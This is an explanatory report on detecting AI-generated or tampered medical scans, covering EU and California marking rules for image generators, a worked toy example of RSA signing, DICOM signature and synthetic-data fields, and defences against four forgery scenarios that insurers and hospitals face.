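Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to put detectable, machine-readable marks on the output. This duty began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026. Both dates have passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

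The duty applies to certain types of content, whatever their subject, so it covers X-rays. In its guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission (2026) also includes edited and three-dimensional images, which should bring in tampered X-rays and generated CT scans. The duty has exceptions for standard editing and for changes that do not substantially alter the original. These would probably cover software that only reduces the noise in a real scan. Otherwise, many genuine scans would carry an AI mark.

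Generators that researchers develop and use solely for science are exempt from marking, along with their images. The exemption makes sense for an experiment on radiologists, but the images may be unmarked if they later end up in a public dataset.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in the EU AI Act's marking requirement. A company that offers the public an image generator built on an open model must mark its output, even if the whole system is free. A developer who publishes only the model does not have to, although the Commission encourages it. People who use a generator for purely private purposes are exempt from the Act's separate duty to label deepfakes. Someone who regularly profits from forged scans might not count as a private user, but a person willing to commit fraud is unlikely to label the images anyway.

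The Commission also wants checking tools that work across companies and, ideally, run on the user's own computer. Until common standards exist, each company may rely on its own tool if that tool works with the others. Insurers and hospitals would benefit more from a shared local checker than from any other part of these rules, because they could test a patient's scan for every participating company's marks without sending the scan to any of those companies.

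California's AI Transparency Act has similar aims. As amended in 2025, it applies from 2 August 2026 to providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, offer users a visible label, and provide a free checking tool. The law's definition of an image is broad enough to include medical images, though it does not single them out. It goes further than the EU on open-weight models, because websites that host models for download may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the disclosure from January 2027. That would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

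### How to sign a scan

To sign a scan, the machine calculates a hash from all the pixels and combines it with a private key, which only the machine or the hospital holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to make one.

A toy example shows why a single changed pixel matters. Suppose a scan has only four pixels, with grey values of 90, 92, 95 and 140. For a simple hash, the machine multiplies each value by its position, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

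hash = (1 × 90 + 2 × 92 + 3 × 95 + 4 × 140) mod 33 = 1,119 mod 33 = 30

The private key is 7 and the public key is 3. The machine signs by raising the hash to the power of 7 and taking the remainder again:

signature = 30⁷ mod 33 = 24

An insurer who receives the scan calculates the hash independently and gets 30. The insurer then applies the public key to the signature:

24³ mod 33 = 30

The two numbers match, so the scan passes. If someone changes the second pixel from 92 to 93, a difference nobody could see, the sum becomes 1,121 and the hash becomes 32. The signature still gives 30, so the check fails. The forger would need a new signature for 32, which requires the private key.

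This is a miniature version of RSA, a widely used signature method. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and a modern hash can have 78 or more, so nobody can feasibly find a different scan with the same hash. The hospital also needs a certificate from an organisation the insurer trusts, confirming that the public key belongs to that hospital. Otherwise a forger could create a pair of keys and claim to be a hospital.

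A signature works equally well against a crude fake and against the edited X-rays that Wang's radiologists usually missed, because checking it does not involve judging how the image looks. Better image generators therefore do not weaken it.

### What DICOM provides

DICOM files can already hold digital signatures, but signing is optional. DICOM's proposed revision *Update digital signatures and hash algorithms* (2025) describes how software hashes selected data fields, signs the hash, and stores the signature with the signer's certificate and the time. The fields can include the pixels, the patient's name and the examination date.

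The choice of which fields to sign matters because a signature that covers only the pixels will still be valid if someone replaces the patient's name.

Under one arrangement in the current standard (DICOM, 2026), the technician or doctor who approves a scan can request a signature. Anyone can later use it to confirm that the pixels are the ones the approver saw. The arrangement still permits MD5 and SHA-1, two old hash methods for which researchers have produced different files with the same hash, so hospitals should use SHA-256, which it also permits.

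Signatures can also break for innocent reasons, such as an archive recompressing a scan to save space or a clerk correcting a misspelt name. DICOM (2026) therefore includes optional rules for archives that store and forward every value exactly as it arrived. Without these rules, a hospital could end up with many broken signatures on scans that nobody had tampered with, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

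Since 2024, a DICOM file has been able to include a separate "Synthetic Data" field, whose value, "yes" or "no", records whether the scan is artificial. Researchers want realistic test data, so the rest of a synthetic scan's file can look entirely authentic. It may name a real scanner model and give an X-ray voltage, although no X-rays were involved. Any image derived from a synthetic one should carry the label too.

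The label could prevent honest mistakes, such as a researcher reusing artificial X-rays as real ones, if the file stays in DICOM format. It does nothing against fraud, and DICOM's *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) acknowledges that bad actors would ignore it.

### How widely hospitals sign their scans

Searches found no survey of how many hospitals sign their scans, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. *DICOM Part 15 Security and Medical Device Software*, by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that some major equipment did not implement the security part of DICOM as of 2022. Eichelberg and colleagues cite a European study that listed certificates for authenticating hospital systems among good practices that hospitals often neglect. Signing scans requires the same kind of certificate.

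MedCrypt's *Why Secure DICOM Is Poorly Accepted* attributes the poor uptake to a belief that security slows down access to images and to the work of changing established routines. MedCrypt sells security products, and its argument is mainly about encryption. Speed seems less of a concern for signatures, since a computer can hash and sign an X-ray in well under a second. Managing keys and certificates for every scanner in a hospital, some of them many years old, is a bigger burden.

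RSNA recommends automatically attaching a signature linked to the technologist when the machine captures the image, and also recommends invisible watermarks that hold ownership or identity data. The signature seems the better choice for a real scan because it does not change the pixels. A watermark such as SynthID must change them, so a hospital would need good evidence that the changes could never hide or imitate a small sign of disease.

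### Four difficult cases

The most common problem for an insurer would be a JPG from a claimant. Converting a DICOM file to a JPG removes its signature, so an unsigned JPG could be real or fake, and the insurer can only look for a generator's marks. The insurer can solve this by asking for the signed DICOM file. A claimant with a genuine scan can get it from the hospital, but someone who has edited an X-ray cannot produce a valid signature for the edited version. Hospitals could also attach signed C2PA records to the JPGs that patients download, since the standard works for real pictures too. Camera manufacturers are already adopting it, according to OpenAI's *C2PA nas imagens do ChatGPT*. However, a screenshot of the JPG would not keep the C2PA record.

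An intruder inside a hospital might alter a scan before anyone signs it. Mirsky and colleagues did this by intercepting scans on the way to the archive. If the scanner has already signed a scan, an intruder who intercepts it there cannot change it without invalidating the signature. If the archive signs scans when they arrive, it will give a scan with a false tumour a valid signature. Waiting for a doctor's approval before signing can fail in the same way, because radiologists nearly always accepted the scans that Mirsky and colleagues altered. The scanner should therefore sign each image immediately, and the archive and the viewing workstation should both check the signature. Generators' marks don't help here, because an intruder with specialised software has no reason to add any.

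A stolen private key is worse, because the thief can sign any image as the hospital. Once the hospital discovers the theft, it can have the certificate withdrawn, but then it has to decide what to do about all the scans it signed with that key. The signing time in a DICOM file can't show which signatures were made before the theft, because the signer supplies it and the thief can enter any date. DICOM also allows a certified timestamp, with which an outside service confirms when the signature existed. With these timestamps, the hospital can keep trusting scans from before the theft. Giving each scanner its own key would limit the damage further. As with paper certificates, these measures don't protect an insurer from a dishonest hospital.

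Finally, a claimant can submit a genuine scan of somebody else. No generator made it, so it has no mark, and its signature is valid. The insurer can catch the deception if the signature covers the patient's name and date of birth, since the claimant cannot change them without invalidating the signature. The signature should also cover the examination date, or people could reuse X-rays of their own old fractures. But if a friend with a broken wrist goes to the hospital under the claimant's name, the scanner will sign a real X-ray with the wrong identity, and the file will pass every check. Only the hospital can prevent that, by checking the patient's identity before taking the X-ray.

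Removing patients' names for a research dataset breaks any signature that covers the names. DICOM allows several signatures in one file, so a hospital could sign the pixels and the patient's details separately, then delete only the signature on the details before sharing the file. The operator of a registry of sources could then confirm that the image came from that hospital's scanner without learning who the patient is.
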